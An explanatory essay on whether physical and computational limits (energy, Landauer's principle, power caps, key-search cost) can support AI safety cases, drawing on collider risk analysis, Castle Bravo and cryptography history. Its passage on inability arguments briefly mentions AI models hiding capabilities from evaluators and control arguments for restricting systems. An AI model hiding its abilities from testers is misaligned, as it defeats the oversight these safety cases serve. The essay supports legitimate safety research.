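# Physical and Computational Limits as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

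## Safety cases and how a limit can serve as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since 2024, researchers and a few AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. Some of these arguments rest on a limit, namely that the system has too little energy, time, bandwidth, computing power or access to hardware to do the harm in question. Such arguments depend little on what the system would do if it had more.

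Physical limits are appealing as evidence because most evidence about a model concerns its behaviour, which can change with the prompt, the user or the next round of training. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is bound to be incomplete, and proposes safety bounds that physics enforces whatever state the software is in. Such a bound would hold even for a model that nobody understands. But these bounds are hard to find, because an argument that looks physical often rests on physics on only one side.

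### Where safety cases come from

Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to write design rules, and companies demonstrated safety by showing that they had followed them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. In a safety case, the developer instead has to argue that the outcome is acceptable, and the reviewer presumes that it is not until persuaded. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

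Buhl and colleagues list four parts of a safety case: an objective (such as keeping a risk below some threshold), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the claims in the argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The usual complaint is that the people who write a safety case want to conclude that the system is safe, and a reviewer may not notice what they left out. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for failures.

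*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to catastrophic risk from AI. It sorts the arguments into four families and explains them with the example of protecting a diamond from a robber. One can argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot steal anything (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he would not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm says it is safe (deference). For AI, deference means taking the word of another AI system that has earned credibility.

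Limits usually support the inability argument in a safety case, which is the argument that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried or if someone misused it. Clymer and colleagues use "inability" more narrowly, for systems too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting, and would classify a locked room or a slow cable as control. The broader sense used here covers both, because their control argument applies the same reasoning to a system under restrictions.

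Their standard inability argument relies on tests. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which the system might cause the harm and designs safe proxy tasks for them. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any ability it has been hiding or has never had occasion to show. If the model still fails, and developers can argue that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use, they may conclude that it cannot carry out the listed strategies. The argument's weak point is the list, because red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", as Clymer and colleagues write. They ask only that the team be competitive with the real attackers and that developers leave a margin for the strategies it misses. Such a case also stops holding as models improve, which is one reason to look for limits that do not depend on the model being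 weak.

In 2026, AI companies are still far from producing a high-assurance safety case. Such a case would have to show, by an argument that outsiders could audit, that the risk of catastrophe is well under one per cent. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute has built sketches and templates of particular arguments. They object that most of this work starts from a finished model and relies on tests that found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The AI industry also lacks the established standards from which car makers derive their safety requirements.

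Buhl and colleagues sketch an example of an inability case in which a risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. They do not claim that a case built this way would be sound, even for near-term systems.

### The shape of an argument from a limit

Every argument from a limit has the same skeleton:

1. The system has at most C of some resource.
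2. The harm needs at least R of that resource, and R is greater than C.
3. The description of the system leaves out no other route to the harm.

The cap, C, is the most of the resource that the system can have or use. The requirement, R, is the least of it needed to cause the harm by any method, known or unknown. The margin is R divided by C. If the robber can lift 90 kilograms and the diamond is in a 900-kilogram safe, the margin is ten.

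The two numbers look alike on the page, but people come by them in very different ways. To find C, an engineer studies one machine. She can read the rating of the power supply, count the chips and time the cable, and physics often helps her, since the conservation of energy or the speed of light puts a ceiling on what the machine can do however cleverly someone programs it. To find R she would have to study every method of causing the harm, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. R is a minimum over all methods:

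R = min cost(m), over every method m

Analysts can compute the minimum only over the methods they know. Because these are a subset of all methods, the result can equal or exceed the true R but never fall below it, so any error makes the system look safer than it is. An analyst who reports that C is below R has usually shown only that C is below what the best known method requires. If the robber brings a trolley, for example, he needs only enough force to roll the safe, not to lift it.

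So it matters where a limit comes from. A *hard limit* follows from physical law or from a proof with no unproved assumption. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a computer that answers a message within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. A *hardness assumption* is an unproved belief that a mathematical problem has no efficient solution. Some widely used encryption relies on the belief that an ordinary computer cannot split a very large number into its prime factors in any reasonable time. Many able people have looked for a fast method without finding one, which is good evidence but not a proof. A *contingent estimate* is a figure that holds for today's methods, hardware or models and can change without breaking any physical law. Examples include a finding that a certain model fails a certain hacking test and an estimate of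 how many operations it takes to train a model to a certain level of skill.

A single argument can combine all three, but it is then only as strong as its weakest part. If C comes from thermodynamics and R comes from last year's best algorithm, the comparison between them is a contingent estimate, even though C rests on physical law.

A large margin gives some protection against improvements in method. If the margin is a factor of a million, the argument still holds after five tenfold improvements and fails at about the sixth. A safety case can therefore rely on it for years if somebody tracks the improvements. A margin of 1.5 gives almost no protection.

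No margin, however large, helps if the third premise fails. If the robber learns the combination, he can take the diamond even though he can still lift only 90 kilograms and the safe still weighs 900. The classic example in computing is the side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect through which a machine reveals a secret without anyone having to do the demanding calculation that was meant to protect it. For the third premise to hold, nothing outside the analyst's diagram can provide a way around the limit. Analysts can't establish this by calculation. They can only search for other routes, and that search has the same weakness as the red team's list.

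### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Their subject was the safety of particle colliders, but the point is general. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster gives the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability without the condition:

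P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a careful reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks the disaster is unlikely and puts its probability at one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is then just under one in a billion, while the probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

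Holding those two guesses fixed and varying only the calculated risk gives the following:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |
| zero | 1 in a million |

The correction is negligible for ordinary risks. For tiny ones, it makes up almost all of the estimate, so refining the calculation further achieves nothing. The figure of one in 10⁴⁰ comes from *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of odds below that for a black-hole disaster. An argument from a hard limit belongs in the bottom row because it concludes that the harm is impossible. A real risk can remain,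 since the argument itself may be wrong.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low a guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. For AI security it may well be higher than one in a thousand, because attackers look for engineers' mistakes, a problem that physicists assessing a collider don't face. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a threshold of one in ten million a year for catastrophe. If the chance of a flaw were one in a thousand, a developer could stay under that threshold only if the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw were below one in ten thousand, even before adding the risk the developer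 had calculated.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong: the theory, the model and the calculation. In an argument from a limit, the theory is usually the physics behind the cap, and it is the part least likely to fail. The model describes the system's components, which resources count and which routes exist, and most of the risk of error lies in this description. Calculation errors are not rare either, and the chance of making one grows with each step. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, used a chain of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying particle at under two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the chain would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to establish.

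That collider's safety argument did turn out to have a flaw in its model. The argument relied on cosmic rays having struck planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected bound on the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. The collider was safe, but it had operated for five years on the basis of a flawed argument that its expert reviewers had approved.

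For a risk estimate of one in a billion, correcting almost any error would raise the figure, because there is hardly any room below it. This answers the objection that a flaw might just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept a second objection, that their own argument could also be flawed, but they calculate that a reader who is 90 per cent sure the argument is wrong should still raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

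As a remedy, they recommend adding an argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. Two arguments that each have one chance in a thousand of failing will both fail one time in a million, if the failures are independent. The Large Hadron Collider analysis layered three arguments in this way. The first was that black holes would decay at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have become evident by stopping inside the Earth. The third was that even if they were stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars rule out the dangerous kinds. Independence is the hard part to achieve, because two arguments that rely on the same diagram of the system will both fail if the diagram is wrong.

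### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb released 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Ord and colleagues use the test as their example of a model failure. It is a sobering example because the failure happened in a hard science, in a serious experiment whose stakes everyone understood.

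In the usual account, the error concerned the fuel's lithium, which came in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6 to supply tritium for the fusion reaction and treated lithium-7 as inert, but lithium-7 also makes tritium under fast neutrons. The theory was sound but omitted this reaction. Bates and Chadwick (2024) report in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that, on the day of the test, a journal published one of the first estimates of how readily lithium-7 makes tritium. The estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had a figure close to today's, based mostly on measurements that already existed.

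The lithium-7 explanation may be wrong. The National Security Archive noted in 2014 that the exact reason for the miscalculation was still classified, and when Los Alamos reran the problem with modern codes in 2024, lithium-7 contributed rather little to the calculated yield. The original prediction was still wrong, but it is less certain which part of the model caused the error.

The test also shows the difference between a best guess and a cap. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, deny that the 15-megaton yield was a total surprise. At the request of the scientists running the test, the designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and sent it eleven days before the shot. The rule for the whole series was to protect equipment against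 the most probable yield and people against the maximum. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using a private upper limit of more than 15 megatons, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

It did not protect the people downwind. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and fallout also contaminated the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a correct yield figure would not have protected the atolls, because the mushroom cloud's size depends only weakly on the yield. A 7-megaton shot later in the series made a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes.

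At their midnight briefing, the officers had specifically considered Rongelap, the nearest inhabited atoll. As the most pessimistic case, they assumed a wind at around 10,000 feet blowing towards it and calculated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to get there. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that falling particles would spend only an hour or two in that layer before the trade winds below carried them back the other way. This argument from a limit had a margin of at least a factor of six, and it was correct for that layer. But the fallout on Rongelap came from the bulk of the cloud, which was miles higher. The forecasters had expected the upper winds to carry it clear of the atoll to the northeast, and the wind direction differed from the forecast by about ten degrees, well within normal forecast error.

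## The minimum energy of computation

Energy has the firmest physical upper limit of any resource, because a machine cannot use more than its power cable delivers. Physics also sets a minimum energy for computation, but only for one kind of operation, and present chips use thousands of times more than that minimum.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A bit is anything with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, and to erase it is to force it into 0 whatever it held before. The heat for each erased bit is at least

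E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The formula follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many states a system might be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none, so resetting a random bit to 0 removes k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that normally takes kT ln 2 of heat. Cooling the computer does not reduce the total energy needed if the heat ends up in a warm room, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

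The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. Antoine Bérut and colleagues first did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe the apparatus in detail in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). Their bit was a silica bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. A laser beam switched between two points fast enough to make two stable traps, and the bead sat in the left one (0) or the right one (1). To erase the bit, the physicists dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the traps. They then moved the cell containing the water and bead so that the water dragged the bead to the left trap, whichever side it had started on, and turned the laser up again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path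 and averaged it over a few hundred runs at each setting.

Slower erasures gave off less heat. The fitted curve levels off at 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, compared with the predicted minimum of 0.693 kT. According to the same fit, a ten-second push gives off about 1.5 kT, more than twice the minimum. Landauer's principle limits only the average heat over many runs. In individual runs, the random motion of the water sometimes pushed the bead the right way, so some runs gave off less heat than the limit, and in a few the bead absorbed heat.

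One weakness of the experiment was that the push sometimes failed. The physicists accepted settings at which it worked at least 95 per cent of the time and averaged over the successful runs. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes that earlier experiment as a first test under conditions of partial erasure, and confirms the principle using a bead in a trap that gave the experimenters finer control.

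### Computing without erasing

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that a logical operation must dissipate a minimum amount of energy only if it loses information. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had wrongly speculated that every logical operation dissipates kT ln 2 of energy. A NOT gate has no such minimum because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output knows the input. An AND gate does have a minimum because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and so loses information. Engineers can avoid even this minimum with a Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. It can do the work of an AND gate while keeping the inputs, and enough Toffoli gates can carry out any computation.

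A machine built this way fills up with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy it was meant to save. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasure. The machine runs the program forwards, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the program backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Bennett argues that any deterministic computation can be done this way if the machine keeps a copy of the input, and that it need not take much more time or memory than the original. On suitable hardware, the heat per step then approaches zero as the machine runs more slowly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites a supporting experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without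 erasing anything and lost much less energy than kT ln 2.

Reversible computing still requires energy to blank the memory that will hold the answer. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that if a machine is supplied with memory that is already blank, the heat it gives off while storing information can be as small as one likes. The limit returns once the energy used to prepare the memory is counted, or once the machine has to reuse its memory. A computation with a short answer needs little blank memory for its output, however many steps it took.

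The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics and so explains nothing new. Bennett considers this the best objection to the principle and concedes that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. This doesn't weaken a safety case, since few premises are more secure than the second law. More important for a safety case, Bennett also notes that entropy can leave a machine in forms other than heat, for example by disordering the surroundings. Even for erasure, then, calculating the minimum energy from the entropy requires an assumption about how the machine gets rid of the entropy.

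Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed, which also applies to reversible machines. A system with a given energy needs a minimum time to change into a distinguishable state. From this, Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass were available as energy. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, though Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

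### Trying every key

The best-known safety argument from energy comes from computer security. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key until one works. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. If trying a key means changing at least one bit, and each change uses kT ln 2 of energy, the search has a minimum energy that no improvement in chips can reduce.

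A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and searching them all at room temperature would take a minimum of about 10¹⁸ joules. That is a little under 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year, which is roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules. A one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy for the search in 31 years. A large state could also supply it, so thermodynamic limits alone do not protect a 128-bit key.

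The inefficiency of real machines protects such a key against exhaustive search. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules. At that energy, one switch for each possible key would use some 30 years of the world's electricity, and testing a key takes thousands of switches. The protection is ample, but it is an estimate that depends on the efficiency of current machines.

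For a 256-bit key, changing a bit 2²⁵⁶ times would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will emit roughly 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime, so the attacker would need the lifetime output of more than a trillion Suns. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised a version of this argument that assumes a computer as cold as deep space. In *The Doghouse* (2009), he estimates that a typical supernova, leaving out the neutrinos, would release enough energy for such a computer to go through every state of a 219-bit counter. A 256-bit counter would take 2³⁷ supernovae, or about 137 billion. He concludes that a brute-force attack will stay infeasible until computers "occupy something other than space".

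That conclusion is too strong because it repeats von Neumann's mistake of assuming that every change of a bit must dissipate energy. Goldberg (2001) pointed out in *septillion operations per second*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the argument ignores reversible computing. Counting is reversible, since every number has exactly one predecessor. A reversible machine could test a key, undo the test and move on to the next number, erasing nothing until it had found the answer.

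Lloyd's speed limit does cover reversible machines, but it is far too loose to help the argument. At one operation per key, his one-kilogram computer would try all 128-bit keys in less than a trillionth of a second. Trying all 256-bit keys in a year, at the same speed per kilogram, would require a computer of about 7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, roughly a ten-thousandth of the mass of the Moon. A bank need not worry about such machines because nobody knows how to build them, but that is a judgement about engineering, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

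Quantum search also weakens the argument. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one key among N in roughly √N steps, so a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Even if every step used kT ln 2, the total would be the same attainable 10¹⁸ joules as before. Schneier is probably still right that a quantum computer could not search so large a space in practice, but the reason is now the speed of quantum hardware rather than energy. The steps must run one after another, and at a billion a second they would take about 10²² years.

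All of these figures also assume that the attacker tries keys one by one or searches them blindly. A better mathematical attack on the cipher would need fewer steps, and the energy calculation doesn't show whether such an attack exists. The 10⁵⁶ joules is the energy that one method would need on one kind of machine, so the enormous margin for 256-bit keys is good evidence of security only against an attacker who uses that method and that kind of machine.

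### The brain and the distance to the minimum

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use, so the minimum power needed for human-level thought can be no more than about 20 watts. No law about energy can therefore rule out human-level ability in a small device, and a safety case cannot use a system's 20-watt power draw to argue that it is too weak to plan or deceive as a person does.

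Takahashi reaches the same conclusion from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He explicitly states the philosophical assumption that a machine that computes what the brain computes would have the same cognitive abilities. The brain's existence also doesn't show how hard such a design is to find. The brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and its 20 watts do not include the energy used in that search. These reservations affect estimates of when somebody might build such a device, but they don't support a claim that physics forbids it.

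At Landauer's minimum, 20 watts could in principle power the computation of some 70,000 brains, assuming each brain performs 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second and each operation erases about ten bits. One brain's computation would need only about 0.3 milliwatts at room temperature. Takahashi's figure for switching energy is about 3,500 times the minimum for erasing one bit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give a wider and higher range of 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules for switching a logic gate in CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips.

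Part of this gap will be hard to close. A bit held by a barrier of only kT ln 2 would keep flipping at random, and Ho and colleagues think that reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more energy. A single four-bit multiplication also needs at least about 30 transistor switches, and perhaps 3,000 including the control circuits. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 200 million times Landauer's minimum, and charging the wires probably now uses more energy than switching transistors.

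Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They aim only to be right within a factor of ten. For the transistors alone, they give a range of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. They exclude reversible designs, which would violate the estimate's assumption that a transistor loses its stored energy each time it switches.

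Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the question to everything that could improve AI in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. For chips within the current technology, the note adopts Ho and colleagues' factor of 200. For chips at Landauer's limit, it reasons that an operation on two eight-bit numbers takes in sixteen bits and outputs eight, so it loses at least eight bits, or about ten with intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, around three million times today's figure of about 10¹³. Allowing for reliability as Ho and colleagues do would reduce this gain by a factor of ten to a hundred, but reversible computing could more than make up for the reduction.

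The software estimate is larger and much less certain. Forethought estimates that a human's lifetime of learning involves about 10²⁴ operations and projects that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not then released, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution searched blindly within the constraints of biology. Forethought therefore adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

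That range spans a factor of a million, and the estimate doesn't rest on any physical law. It starts from a projection about one model and an admitted guess that the model's operations are worth as much as the brain's. Even so, it would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude before a developer could argue that software has little room to improve. An inability argument that depends on current software should therefore be treated as valid only until a stated date.

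### Power supply as a cap

A data centre's power supply is easy to measure and hard to hide, which makes it a tempting cap on what the AI inside can do. The number of operations follows from

operations per second = power × operations per joule

The power draw is a physical property of the building, while the operations per joule depend on the chips. The table lists the resulting operations per second for a hall that draws one megawatt. It mixes operations of different precision, so the comparisons are rough.

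| Hardware | Operations per joule | Operations per second on one megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Present chips, by Forethought's figure | 10¹³ | 10¹⁹ |
| CMOS with Ho and colleagues' 200-fold improvement | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Landauer's minimum, ten bits erased per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Reversible hardware | no limit from Landauer | no limit from Landauer |

The same cable can therefore power three million times as many operations without violating Landauer's principle. Even with present chips, at 10¹⁹ operations per second, the hall would need only about 28 hours to do as much computation as Forethought estimates for a lifetime of human learning, if every chip stayed fully busy.

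Chips improve more slowly than software. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, a gain of roughly 30 per cent a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms make running models about three times as efficient each year, and calls this estimate conservative. Together the two trends would cut the energy needed for a fixed AI task nearly fourfold each year. The paper warns that more advanced systems may need much more computing, so the most capable models may not use less energy even if each operation does. A power cap would still become less effective over time at limiting any task that today's models can already do.

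Even a count of operations can understate what a data hall can do. In November, Li (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips.

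A power cap is most useful when inspectors also know which chips it covers. They can then multiply the metered power by the chips' efficiency to get a reliable upper limit on operations, which holds until someone replaces the hardware. The limit on useful work is less stable because a developer can install a better algorithm overnight. At the rates above, a thousandfold energy margin in a safety case would disappear in about five years.

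## Codes that were too costly to break

Cryptographers have relied on margins far larger than a thousandfold for long enough that many of their estimates have been tested. An encryption scheme rests on an argument from a limit, in which the limited resource is the attacker's computing power. Such arguments failed in the famous cases of RSA-129, DES and Venona, each at a different one of the three premises.

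### RSA-129

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's mathematics column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA, a cipher invented by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anyone can encrypt an RSA message using a large public number, but reading it requires the two primes whose product is that number. The inventors encrypted a sentence with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129, and offered $100 to the first person to read it. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day.

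The RSA-129 challenge, published in 1977, went unsolved for 17 years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors of its 129-digit number, after some 600 volunteers had lent them about 1,600 machines over eight months. The decrypted message was "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage".

The job took about 5,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is what a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a good minicomputer in 1977. That makes it possible to separate the gain from better methods from the gain from more and faster machines:

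| | Time to factor | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate, 1977 | 40 quadrillion years | |
| 1994 method on one 1977 minicomputer | 5,000 years | 8 trillion times |
| 1994 method on the volunteers' machines | 8 months | 7,500 times |

Most of the factor of 7,500 came from running many machines at once. The split is rough and, if anything, understates the gain from better methods, because Rivest's estimate assumed computers faster than a minicomputer.

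The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored, because the difference between the two numbers often shares a factor with N. If N is 1,649, for example, dividing 41² and 43² by N leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by N. The difference between 41 × 43 and 80 is 1,683, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649. Computers can collect the remainders independently, which let the volunteers divide the work.

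Much of the gain was available almost from the start. The inventors' own paper on RSA, published in February 1978, gave the running time of a method by Richard Schroeppel as

operations = exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take 19,000 years at a million operations per second. The column's estimate is about two trillion times longer, so it came from either a much slower method or a mistake. The same paper recommended 200-digit numbers, for which the formula gives 3.8 billion years. A German team factored a 200-digit challenge number in 2005.

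### DES

People broke the Data Encryption Standard (DES) by testing keys until one worked, without finding a faster method. The US National Bureau of Standards adopted DES in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which allows 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys. One chip that tests a million keys a second would take about 2,300 years to try them all. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a million such chips would take 20 hours, and that an intelligence agency could build the machine for about $20 million.

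Officials did not accept that the key was too short. The bureau held two workshops on the standard in 1976 and kept the 56-bit key. In 1978 a Senate committee reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had convinced IBM, the designer, that a reduced key size was sufficient. The government renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1997, after volunteers on the internet had found a DES key in a few months, the FBI director Louis Freeh told senators that thousands of linked computers working for four months might decrypt one message, but that this would be too slow to help in a kidnapping.

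In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine had about 1,850 custom chips and tested some 90 billion keys a second. It found the key after trying a quarter of the possible keys, which was a little lucky. Trying all of them would have taken nine days, so the average search would take four or five.

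The requirement had stayed the same for 21 years, since the attacker still had to try keys one by one. The mistake was in the estimate of the cap, the computing power that an opponent could afford. A defender can predict this by following the price of chips, as Diffie and Hellman had done. Trying every 128-bit key would take the same machine 2⁷² times longer, and the energy needed would also become a serious obstacle.

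### Venona

A one-time pad is a cipher that no amount of computing can break. The sender turns the message into digits and adds a random key digit to each, dropping any carry. If an encrypted digit is 7, the original could be 3 (with key digit 4), 9 (with key digit 8), or any other digit, and every key digit is equally likely. Likewise, any text of the right length fits the whole encrypted message under exactly one key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the original except its length. In symbols, P(message | ciphertext) = P(message). Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a proof of this in 1949. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's methods or machines, so this is a hard limit in the full sense.

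The proof requires that the key be random, secret and never used twice. Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads in the 1940s, but for a few months in early 1942 the office that produced the pads printed duplicates of some 35,000 pages. If two messages use the same page, subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages, which is not random. American codebreakers noticed the duplication in 1943. Under the project later named Venona, they and their British colleagues worked on the messages until 1980 and read some or all of about 3,000, out of hundreds of thousands intercepted. They recovered nearly half of the 1944 spy traffic between New York and Moscow, but under 2 per cent of the 1942 traffic. The decrypted messages helped to identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

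Shannon's theorem still holds, and the messages sent on unduplicated pages remain unread. The printing office broke a condition of the proof by duplicating pages, probably because wartime demand for key pages had exceeded its capacity to make them. Heavy demand for key is inherent in the method, since Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as much key as message. An AI developer could protect a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with a one-time pad, but would then have to keep a terabyte of key just as secret.

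### Why almost all encryption rests on unproved beliefs

For that reason nearly everyone uses short keys. A 256-bit key can encrypt a terabyte, but it cannot give perfect secrecy, because normally only one of the possible keys decrypts the data into anything sensible. The encrypted data is therefore enough to identify the key, and only the difficulty of finding it protects the data. In public-key systems such as RSA, the published key fully determines the private one.

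Nobody has proved that this work is necessary, for factoring or for any similar problem, because a proof would have to cover every possible algorithm. Cryptographers can often give a conditional proof instead. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that an efficient attack on many public-key schemes would also give an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody knows how hard that problem is. Such a proof rules out a careless design, but someone could still find a faster way to solve the underlying problem.

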